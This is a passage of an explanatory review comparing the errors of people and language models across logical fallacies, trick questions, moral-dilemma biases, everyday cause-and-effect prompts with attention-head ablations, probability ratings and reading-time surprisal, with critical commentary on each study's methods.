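| Gave the predicted fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Accepted the predicted fallacy when asked about it | 18% | 23% | 20% |

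GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3, but also more fallacious ones. Both could rise because the share of answers that were wrong in some other way fell from 26% to 2%. However, the comparison covers only three models from one company, and the number of fallacies hardly rose when the models only had to judge a conclusion.

### The study of 383 problems

*Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which Koralus also co-wrote, tested the idea on 38 models. The researchers' software altered textbook problems at random and kept 383 for which the theory predicts a fallacy. It then set each problem in one of 12 imaginary situations, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that knowledge of the subject wouldn't help. The researchers asked the models what followed and warned them that the answer might be nothing.

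To measure a model's strength, the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then calculated what share of each model's wrong answers were predicted fallacies:

share = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

Stronger models tended to have a larger share (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.027). The coefficient ρ is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Model strength had no relation to accuracy, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%.

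Reversing the premises also had an effect, turning 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of these fallacies might also have disappeared if the researchers had asked the same question again, so the percentages may overstate the effect of order. The effect wasn't clearly larger in stronger models. Reversal removed 88% of the fallacies for one version of GPT-3.5 and 20% for the much stronger Gemma 3 27B.

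The correlation between strength and human-like errors is fairly weak. Squaring ρ gives 0.13, so strength accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranking by share. The p-value also depends on the 38 models being independent, but many are successive versions from the same company and probably share training data and methods.

Predicted fallacies can also make up a larger share of a model's errors even when the model commits fewer of them. The most accurate model got 91.7% of the problems right, which leaves about 32 wrong answers if it answered all 383. The least accurate model would have about 312. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the first model's errors and a tenth of the second's were predicted fallacies. The first model would have committed 16 and the second 31. These human errors would be five times as large a share of the first model's mistakes, even though it made about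 half as many of them. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's strength and its absolute number of fallacies. The 2025 title is therefore misleading if a reader takes "more" to mean a larger number.

No people attempted the 383 problems, so what counts as human-like also depends on a single theory. Other experiments do support the theory. In one, 60% of people accepted a fallacy that the theory predicts about which player holds an ace, and Mascarenhas and Koralus's *Illusory inferences* (2015) found that premises with "some" mislead people in much the same way as premises with "or". But the new problems were made by randomly changing old ones, and people might answer some of them differently.

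The scoring method also makes the lack of a link with accuracy less surprising. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it followed logically from the premises, so a model could be right by repeating a premise. A weak model that mostly repeated premises might therefore score higher than a strong one whose more informative answers were sometimes wrong.

The version presented at a 2026 conference has a more neutral title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. Richardson and colleagues now claim only a correlation, which they say doesn't by itself imply that people and models share an internal process. They mention that stronger models may have trained on more examples of flawed human reasoning, or that post-training may push models towards similar habits.

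### Sorting errors on grid puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared the errors of people and models without first predicting what they would be. They used ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The wrong answers came from a dataset of over 1,700 people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second of which ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

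For each puzzle, the researchers had a short program that carried out the correct rule. They asked another language model to edit a few lines so that the program would produce a particular wrong answer, then ran the edited program to check. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The method found a program for about half of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the models' errors.

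The researchers then had a language model sort these programs into seven types of mistake, with an eighth group for the rest. The most common mistake, for people and for every model setting, was basing a decision on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. It made up 45% of human errors and 43% to 64% of the models' errors. Both people and models also tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one. GPT-OSS-120B simplified more when it had less time to reason.

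The order of the examples seemed to matter more to people than to the models. On one set of puzzles, 41% of the human rules that fitted only some of the examples fitted the first one or the first few, while 17% fitted the last. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort had a similar preference, with 36% against 22%. At medium effort it leaned towards the last. LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may put simpler examples first, which could produce the human pattern without any effect of order. But the models faced the same puzzles, so this wouldn't explain why most of them lacked the preference. Rearranging the examples would be a better test, and closer to what Richardson and colleagues did with premises, but the researchers didn't do this.

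People and models made similar types of mistake, but not consistently on the same puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model setting's at only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Two solvers can both tend to use the wrong feature but do so on different puzzles.

The sorting isn't fully reliable. When the researchers made artificial errors of known types, the whole procedure identified the type at most about 76% of the time. Language models both proposed and sorted the programs, so the models' tendencies may have made the two profiles look more alike.

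### Trick questions

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In another problem from the test, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake in 47 days, but many people say 24.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tests models on 150 new versions of these problems and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. Early models like GPT-2 mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting answer, 56% of the time for BLOOM and 63% for LLaMA.

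The tendency peaked in OpenAI's text-davinci models. One of them, text-davinci-003, which had also made the mistakes in faul_sname's Python session, gave the tempting but wrong answer to 86.7% of the 150 maths problems and the correct one to 5.3%. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The model gave the cooker's price as $160 instead of $80.

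The model hadn't simply copied that answer, because the problem was new. It could also do the arithmetic, since it solved every problem of this type once the researchers removed the misleading "more than" phrase. It seems to have answered an easier question instead, a mistake psychologists also find in people. Telling the model to think step by step raised its score on the maths problems only to 18%.

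The slips almost disappeared in later models. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 79.5% of the 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97%. Hagendorff and Fabi thought the most likely reason was extra training in writing out reasoning steps, though OpenAI hadn't published the details.

This rise and fall happened several model generations ago, but it is still informative. A model has to understand a question fairly well before it can fall for the trick, and has to improve further to answer correctly. That may also explain part of the correlation in the 383-problem study. A weak model that misreads the premises will make errors that no theory of human reasoning predicts, so as it improves, the predicted fallacies become a larger share of its remaining errors.

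It's less clear why the same GPT-4 gave more of the predicted fallacies than GPT-3 on Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's problems. Perhaps writing out the steps helps more with a price, which the model can check by addition, than with a card problem, where it can write faulty steps as fluently as correct ones. Everyday questions about cause and effect differ from both, since they often have no formal procedure to follow.

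### Moral choices and exaggerated biases

A model can also have a human bias more strongly than people do. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome.

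Further studies with 474 and 491 people found a second bias in the models that people didn't have. Many models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. For example, a model might say no when asked whether to do something, and also say no when asked whether to avoid doing it. PsyPost reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models also showed both biases on everyday dilemmas, while people showed neither.

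Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without chatbot training and concluded that the chatbot training probably caused both biases. If so, we can learn little from these errors about next-token prediction on human text.

The way a model picks its answers can also exaggerate a bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer inaction in some dilemma, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. It will choose inaction 60% of the time if it samples its answers, but every time if it always gives the most probable one. But the way it picks answers can't create a bias that people lack.

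Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' moral choices. They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines what a bias towards "no" consists of, using 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model had to say whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A consistent model should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model that answers "no" to both may be biased towards the word itself or towards the second option.

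To separate the two, Huang also printed "no" first. Let d be how much more often a model supports the action when "yes" expresses support than when "no" does. It is zero for a consistent model and can range from −1 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" printed first, and Huang's results imply −0.49 with "no" printed first. The pull of the word is the average of the two, and the pull of position is half the difference:

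word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

So the model had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward whatever came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed no clear bias toward rejection. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, had almost no bias in the original format (−0.08). With neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, the largest such bias of any model tested.

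When models instead stated their decisions in their own words, two other models classified those decisions and agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. The results also broadly matched the models' ratings of each option on a numerical scale. A "no" bias like Sonnet 4.5's is therefore mostly an effect of the answer format, and is little evidence of the model's moral judgement.

A language model can show an exaggerated bias even when it isn't choosing between two answers. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) found that GPT-4o was more biased than people when judging competence from faces, and the effect persisted when it used a nine-point scale.

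## Everyday cause and effect

Much everyday reasoning is about what will happen next, such as whether a dropped glass will break. This reasoning has no formal rules to misapply, so it offers a different test of whether people and models go wrong in the same way. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave people and models the same short scenarios, then looked inside the models to find out why their answers resembled people's. The study is the most direct defence of the common-process explanation.

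### World models and pattern matching

When a language model solves a problem but fails on a slight variation, critics often say that it was only matching patterns. They assume that people use a world model, an internal representation of how things work that gives the right answer whatever objects are involved. Someone with a good world model of directions knows that turning around doesn't change what is to the north, whether that is Chicago or a painting.

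In pattern matching, the whole situation prompts the answer. The word "Chicago" may bring to mind a map, where north is fixed. "The painting" may bring to mind a museum, where people think in terms of front and behind. The question about Chicago would then be easier than the one about the painting, although the two are logically the same.

Studdiford and Lupyan think people mostly reason by matching patterns too. They cite Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes call 798 odd. Many who correctly call it even still consider it "less even" than 400.

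### The scenarios

The researchers recruited 162 people online and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast, which left 142. Each person answered 55 of 433 prompts. A prompt described a small event with one word or phrase left blank, and the person chose between two ways to fill it. Two of the prompts were:

- The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets warmer/colder.
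- The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets warmer/colder.

In the answer key, the first answer is "warmer" and the second is "colder". Other prompts gave the outcome but left out part of the cause. In one, the soup got colder when Ali turned on the stove, but the prompt left out where the soup was.

The researchers gave the same prompts to 46 models. For the 42 whose weights are public, they calculated a score from the probabilities of the two options:

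score = log(P(right option) / P(wrong option))

A score of 0 means the model assigns both options the same probability. At 2.67, the right option is about 14 times as probable as the wrong one, and at −0.98, the wrong option is about 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

People chose the right option 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model that matched them best was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, which got 61% right. The table shows results for eight of the eleven categories.

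| What the prompts test | Example | People correct | Gemma's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of state | Ali pours water in a cup. Is the cup wet? | 92% | 15.69 |
| A change of position | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw down. Does the other go up? | 88% | 12.02 |
| No change of state | Ali fills the sink. Is the empty glass on the table wet? | 79% | 2.67 |
| Front, back, left and right of distant places | Chicago is in front of Ali, who turns around. | 75% | 4.51 |
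| No change of position | Ali is behind a statue and turns around. | 70% | −0.98 |
| Front, back, left and right of nearby things | A painting is in front of Ali, who turns around. | 67% | 1.29 |
| Compass directions of distant places | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. | 64% | −2.45 |
| Compass directions of nearby things | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. | 58% | −7.31 |

Gemma's scores and human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across all the categories, with the two kinds of blank counted separately. Both Gemma and people did well when an action had its usual effect and worse when it had none. Gemma was the best match among 46 models, so the correlation probably overstates the similarity somewhat, but the other open models showed broadly the same pattern.

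Within a category, the match on individual prompts was only moderate. It persisted when the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how low a probability GPT-2 assigned to the text. People also differ from one another, which limits how well anything can predict one person's answers. In 15 of the 22 combinations of category and blank, Gemma predicted an individual's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did.

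The prompts were new, so copying is unlikely to explain these results. But each question had only one wrong option, so a person and a model that both missed it had to give the same wrong answer. The experiment can therefore show that the same questions were hard for people and models, but not that both chose the same mistake from several possible ones.

### Coffee, stew and a second try

People answered correctly 85% of the time when the soup was on the stove, but only 31% of the time when it was on the table. Yet when the prompt said that the soup got colder and asked where it was, 95% correctly chose the table, so they knew that soup on a table cools.

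To isolate the effect of content, the researchers wrote six scenarios and changed only the object, using 16 objects in each. For example, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma's answers varied with the object even more than people's did. Its scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.40 over the 96 prompts, explaining about 16% of the variation.

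To check whether people made mistakes because they weren't paying attention, the researchers tested a second group (70 people according to the results, 49 according to the methods) and later in the session repeated the questions each person had got wrong. An error the first time multiplied the odds of an error the second time by 3.84. For example, a 25% chance of missing a question would rise to about 56% if the person had missed it before. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Random guessing wouldn't produce this consistency, or a score of under 1% on a question with two options.

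Another worry was that some online participants might have used chatbots. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate cluster of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's and found no sign of one. They also collected the main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys became common.

### Switching off parts of the model

The researchers then examined the models' internal workings. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which pass information from one token to another. For instance, one head might carry information about the painting to the position where the model produces its answer.

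The researchers classified heads by swapping their outputs between prompts. For the prompt about a painting north of Ali, the procedure was:

1. Write three variants that change the relation, and therefore the answer, such as "The painting is South of Ali". Write three more that change only the object, such as "The vase is North of Ali".
2. Run the model on one variant and record the output of a single head.
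3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace that head's output with the recorded one.
4. Measure how much the model's score changes.

The effect of a swap is

Δ = score on the original prompt − score after the swap

As an invented example, suppose the original score is 3. If replacing a head's output with its output from the vase prompt lowers the score to 1, Δ is 2. If using its output from the "South of" prompt lowers the score only to 2.8, Δ is 0.2. This head responds more to what the prompt is about than to the relation, so it is content-sensitive. A head with the opposite pattern is abstraction-sensitive. The researchers averaged the effects over all prompts and ranked the heads by the difference between the two. To save computing time, they estimated the effects with a shortcut, and the estimates agreed closely with the results of switching heads off.

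In the first of two tests, they tried to predict human accuracy from the heads' outputs, each time on a prompt they had not used to fit the prediction. With six or more heads of each type, Gemma's content-sensitive heads explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in human accuracy than its abstraction-sensitive heads did.

In the second, they switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, starting with a few and going up to half of the model's heads. After each step they measured how well the model's scores matched human accuracy. Switching off content-sensitive heads damaged the match quickly. On average, the correlation was about 0.2 lower than after switching off the same number of abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Across 15 models the gap was about 0.13. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads did no more damage than switching off random ones.

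Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes models resemble people. They also found heads that respond to abstract relations, but those heads contribute little to the resemblance.

The second test is less decisive than it looks, because switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' preference for right answers more than switching off random heads did. A model that is generally broken will stop resembling people, whatever caused the resemblance. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect all the later layers, while the random heads came from any part of the model. Random heads from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison.

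The researchers repeated both tests on the scenarios in which only the object changed, and the results were similar. This adds little, because the prompts within such a scenario differ only in the object. Any variation in the model's answers has to come from parts of the model that carry information about the object, and disappears without them. The model's behaviour is stronger evidence, because the object shouldn't have affected its answers under an abstract world model.

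### Were they really mistakes?

Readers may have good reasons to let the object affect their answers. If there is stew on the table and Ali turns on the stove, he is probably about to heat the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. People don't usually reheat coffee that way, so the same event suggests something different. A reader with an excellent world model, including what cooks tend to do, might also answer "warmer" for stew and "colder" for coffee. The retest doesn't rule this out, because people who read a story sensibly will probably read it the same way twice.

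Some of the other prompts are odd too. These are four of the paper's examples in shortened form, with the answers counted as right:

| Prompt | Counted as right | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ali bumps a wine glass, and the wine spills on the floor. Where was the glass? | on the floor (not the table) | 27% |
| Ali throws a bowling ball that was close to him. Where is it now? | close to him (not far away) | 10% |
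| Ali bumps a table with a glass on it. Does the glass break? | yes | 75% |
| A painting on Ali's left is moved left. Which side of him is it on now? | right (not left) | 30% |

Wine from a glass on a table can easily end up on the floor. The last answer in the key looks like a mistake, since a painting that starts on Ali's left and moves left is still on his left. When the key is doubtful, a person and a model that both give the sensible answer count as sharing an error, which makes them look alike for the wrong reason.

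Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the prompts are somewhat ambiguous, but reply that they asked only which of two answers was more likely, not which was certain. This is a fair defence of the prompt about the empty glass and the sink, where the glass might get splashed. It doesn't work for the stew prompt, because the disagreement there is about which answer is more likely.

Compass directions give the strongest evidence of real mistakes, because no reading of the story moves a painting from north to south when Ali turns around. When a painting was east of Ali and he turned around, only 31% of people said that it was still east. But compass directions also give the weakest evidence that content affects accuracy. Average accuracy was 64% for distant places and 58% for nearby things, with overlapping margins of error, and the effect of content was much smaller than with coffee and stew.

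The researchers also reply more broadly that most everyday problems are open-ended and depend on particulars, so ignoring them would seldom help. Tasks that do require abstraction, such as arithmetic and syllogisms, are the ones people find hard without diagrams or pen and paper. On this view, pattern matching is good for taking details like the stew into account. That is plausible, but it makes the difference between pattern matching and a detailed world model harder to test, since both would use the particulars. Sorting people's written justifications might help. Someone who writes "he's heating up dinner" has a reason for their answer, while someone who writes "stoves make things hot" has probably missed the word "table".

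The lists also include prompts on which people and models disagreed. When asked where soup that got colder had been, 95% of people answered correctly, but Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from an earlier generation, gave the stove a much higher probability than the correct answer. Gemma gave a probability close to 1 to the answer that someone south of Milwaukee who walks north gets closer to the city, while only 56% of people gave that answer.

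### Evidence from human brains

Studdiford and Lupyan could switch off parts of a model, but they acknowledge that they can't examine human representations directly. Their conclusion about people therefore rests on behaviour, and the objection that two clocks can show the same time but work differently still applies.

Other researchers have measured human brain activity, though with different tasks. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, scanned people as they watched videos of objects interacting. They could decode an object's mass from activity in certain brain regions, even across different scenarios, materials and amounts of friction. Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded from electrodes implanted in two paralysed people. Cells that were active when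 these people judged whether a block tower was stable also predicted whether moving objects would collide.

Both results fit a world model better than a collection of separate patterns. But the participants were watching objects, and someone reading a sentence about soup may do something else. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* explains that the question remains open even for physical scenes, because some experiments suggest that people rely on good-enough shortcuts instead of simulating what will happen. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that the brain's language areas aren't involved in formal logic and that two people with severe language loss could still do it well.

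### Stronger models resemble people less

Gemma-4-12b matched people best but reasoned poorly, scoring only 11 points better than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90% of the prompts right, and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Both did better than people but were worse than Gemma-4-12b at predicting which prompts people would get wrong. Similarly, on trick questions, models became more like people as they improved, and then less like them.

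Studdiford and Lupyan reply that the strongest models differ from people because the models avoid mistakes people make. They doubt that these models reason more abstractly, and suspect that post-training has taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task. They admit that they couldn't look inside the models to check. If their explanation is wrong, their conclusion holds only for weaker models, and models would stop making human-like errors as they get stronger.

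DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it tended to write longer reasoning for prompts that people more often got wrong, even within the same category. This may only mean that some prompts are hard for any solver, as the task explanation would predict.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) found even less resemblance on a different kind of causal problem. It compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which either of two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn. This is called explaining away, and people usually do too little of it.

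To see how large the effect should be, suppose it rains half the time, the sprinkler is on half the time, and each wets the lawn with a probability of 0.8. Something else wets it with a probability of 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) If the causes act independently, the lawn is wet with these probabilities:

- neither cause: 0.1
- one cause: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82
- both causes: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964

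The chance that it rained, given a wet lawn, is then

- sprinkler off: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 89%
- sprinkler on: 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 54%

Learning about the sprinkler should lower the estimate by 35 percentage points. In the actual problems, which were about the economy, the weather and society, the students lowered their estimates by about 10 points on average, and most models lowered theirs by considerably more. These problems gave no probabilities, so they had no exact right answer, but people are well known to lower such estimates too little.

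People also tend to treat one cause as evidence for the other even when they know nothing about the effect, as if a running sprinkler made rain more or less likely. Most models didn't do this. They also relied more strictly on the causes in the problem, while people allowed for unmentioned ones. Dettki and colleagues point out that allowing for other causes may be useful in real life, where lists of causes are seldom complete.

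The strongest models here, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, relied almost completely on the stated causes, even when random strings of letters replaced words like "interest rates". Irrelevant sentences reduced explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. These problems state their causal rules outright, whereas readers must supply the rules themselves in everyday scenarios about soup and stoves, so models may match patterns more there.

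### How likely is it?

Many everyday questions have no right answer, only a more or less likely one. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested people and models on 210 such questions. Each gave a situation and a possible effect, such as a drought that killed the crops or a drought that left the water contaminated. A group of 328 native English speakers rated how likely the effects were from 0 to 100, with 25 to 30 ratings per question. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each question 30 times.

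People's ratings clustered near 0, 50 and 100, with many in between. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle. They agreed with people about effects that were very likely or very unlikely, but not about the uncertain ones.

Kamath and colleagues compared whole sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings have to move on average to turn one set into the other. Suppose three people answer 30, 50 and 70, and a model answers 80 every time. The distance is (50 + 30 + 10) / 3 = 30. If the model answers 50 every time, it matches the people's average, but the distance is still (20 + 0 + 20) / 3, or about 13, because the model's answers don't vary as the people's do.

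A new group of people re-rated 30 of the questions, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. The two groups differed from each other much less than any model differed from people. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap with people but didn't close it.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. Gemini 3 varied less than people on all 210 questions. Making the sampling more random increased variation a little, but models began to produce endless nonsense before they varied as much as people. Giving the model a different character for each answer, such as a barista in Ottawa or a factory worker in Detroit, also had a limited effect. More reasoning made no significant difference to a model's typical rating on any of the 30 questions tested.

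The comparison of variation is a little unfair, because it compares 30 answers from one model with answers from 30 different people. One person answering the same question 30 times would probably vary less than 30 people do. But this difference doesn't explain why models avoid the middle of the scale, since individual people often gave ratings near 50.

As in the soup experiment, models and people agreed somewhat about which questions were difficult. Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning on questions that people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.50. Reasoning length was much less closely related to how long people took to answer, with a correlation of no more than 0.25 for any model. In 90 of 100 pieces of reasoning the researchers read, the model considered other things that might have happened. People may do this too, but the researchers didn't ask them to write down their reasoning.

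These findings are compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how extreme they are. If people rate three events at 40, 50 and 60 and a model rates them at 5, 50 and 95, the correlation is perfect, although the model is far more certain. The two studies also used different kinds of model. The closest matches to people in the soup experiment were fairly small models that answered immediately, whereas Kamath and colleagues tested only reasoning models. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which matched people poorly in each. Giving small models and people the soup prompts with a scale from 0 to 100 would show whether the small models match people's uncertainty or only find the same questions hard.

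## Reading hard sentences and recalling digits

People predict upcoming words when they read. They read predictable words faster, and their brains respond less strongly to them. If learning by prediction gives models and people similar weaknesses, the similarity should be easiest to find in reading, because both predict the same text one word at a time.

### Surprisal and reading times

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is, in bits, is its surprisal:

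surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

Suppose a model is given "I purchased a" and assigns a probability of 1/64 to "banana" and 1/65,536 to "cassowary". The surprisal of "banana" is then 6 bits and of "cassowary" 16 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, surprisal is the penalty a model receives in training, so as a model gets better at next-token prediction, real text has lower surprisal on average.

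Surprisal theory holds that the time a reader needs for a word is proportional to its surprisal. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite an estimate of about 2 milliseconds per bit, based on surprisal from GPT-2. At that rate, a reader should spend about 20 milliseconds longer on "cassowary" than on "banana", if the words are otherwise alike.

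To test the theory, researchers measure reading times by tracking people's eyes or having them press a key to reveal each word. As *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) explains, they then fit two regressions. One predicts reading times from simple facts such as the word's length, frequency and position, and the other also uses the language model's surprisal. The more that adding surprisal improves the prediction, the better the model fits human reading.

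On ordinary text, it reliably improves the prediction. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in eleven languages, and a straight-line relationship across more than 2.2 million measurements in English. Reading a word slowly isn't a mistake, so this is not strictly a shared error. But reading times show word by word where people have difficulty, in much more detail than right or wrong answers do.

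### Why better models fit worse

Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this relationship has since reversed. Newer models find text more predictable than people do, and their surprisal explains less about how people read. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) recounts a study of the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. The fit to reading times peaked after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the way through training.

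Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. The first is memory of the training text. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion and retains a far larger share of them. To use invented numbers, a model trained on the fact that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits of surprisal, while a reader who doesn't know the fact might give it a probability of one in a thousand, or 10 bits. An analysis of reading times found that proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and that the gap was wider for larger models.

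The second is memory of the current text. A transformer can look back at any earlier word in its input, however far away. If a story mentions onions and returns to them thousands of words later, the model can easily predict the second mention. A person halfway through a long novel may not remember who the characters are.

This second advantage also lets models avoid some human errors. Many people accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they match the verb with the wrong noun. Transformers make this mistake much less often. People also struggle to work out what ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but model surprisal doesn't predict how much people slow down at "ate".

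Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their account as preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts such as newspaper articles, which don't vary how much a reader has to know or remember. They propose asking readers whether they already knew facts like Elvis's birthplace, then checking whether that knowledge sped up their reading.

Michaelov and Levy suspect instead that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. In data from 470 people reading 55 passages, surprisal based on a word's frequency, or on just the word before it, correlated with reading times better than surprisal based on longer stretches of text. The Pythia models fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics. Michaelov and Levy point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds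 on a word, so the eyes may have to move on before the brain has made full use of the context.

If this is right, a reader might know about Tupelo but not use that knowledge in time to affect their eye movements. People should then predict more like large models when they have time to think, and there is some evidence that they do. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with people's guesses for the next word of 3,085 sentences, with at least 100 people per sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most popular guesses included "hive" and "swarm". Larger models generally matched the guesses better, although even the best-matching model had a correlation of only 0.49. When three quarters of people gave the same word, that model typically gave it a probability of about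 a quarter.

The intermediate predictions of large models may also be more human-like than their final ones. *The Depth of a Prediction* describes a study of 30 models in which surprisal from the middle layers fitted reading times better than surprisal from the last layer. However, the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset using the same data they tested it on, which makes the fit look better than it is.

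### People playing the prediction game

People can also try next-token prediction themselves. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a game in which 60 people guessed each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3.

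The game put people at a disadvantage because they had to guess tokens, which are sometimes fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. That may be because the fragments confused people, or because leaving them out also removed many rare names, which models predict well. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

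In a second game, closer to what models are trained to do, 54 people saw two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2, and rated how likely each was on a scale with 11 fixed values. People again did worse than a small version of GPT-2. This result is less reliable because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and someone who guessed well could still score badly by being overconfident.

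People write much better than GPT-2 even though they predict worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A model that was only as good as a person at predicting the next token would be weaker than GPT-Neo-125M and would write far worse than a person. So even if people learn partly by prediction, their skill with language can't depend on predicting exact words as well as a model does.

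### Sentences that mislead the reader

A garden-path sentence leads readers to an interpretation that turns out to be wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then reach "ran" and have to start again. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the mistake.

Language models' surprisal rises at the word where people slow down, but far too little to explain the delay. Timkey and colleagues discuss sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone fed the lamb to the girl. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it than they did when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal was only about 4 bits higher. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

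One possible reason is that a model can consider several interpretations at once, while a person commits to one. Oh and Linzen suggest that this also results from the models' better short-term memory. Timkey and colleagues, including Linzen, tested the idea with a type of language model that predicts grammatical structure as well as words, which let them limit how many interpretations it kept. Cutting the number from 1,000 to one increased the predicted delay, but not nearly enough. The predicted delay was still far too small when they removed the correct interpretation.

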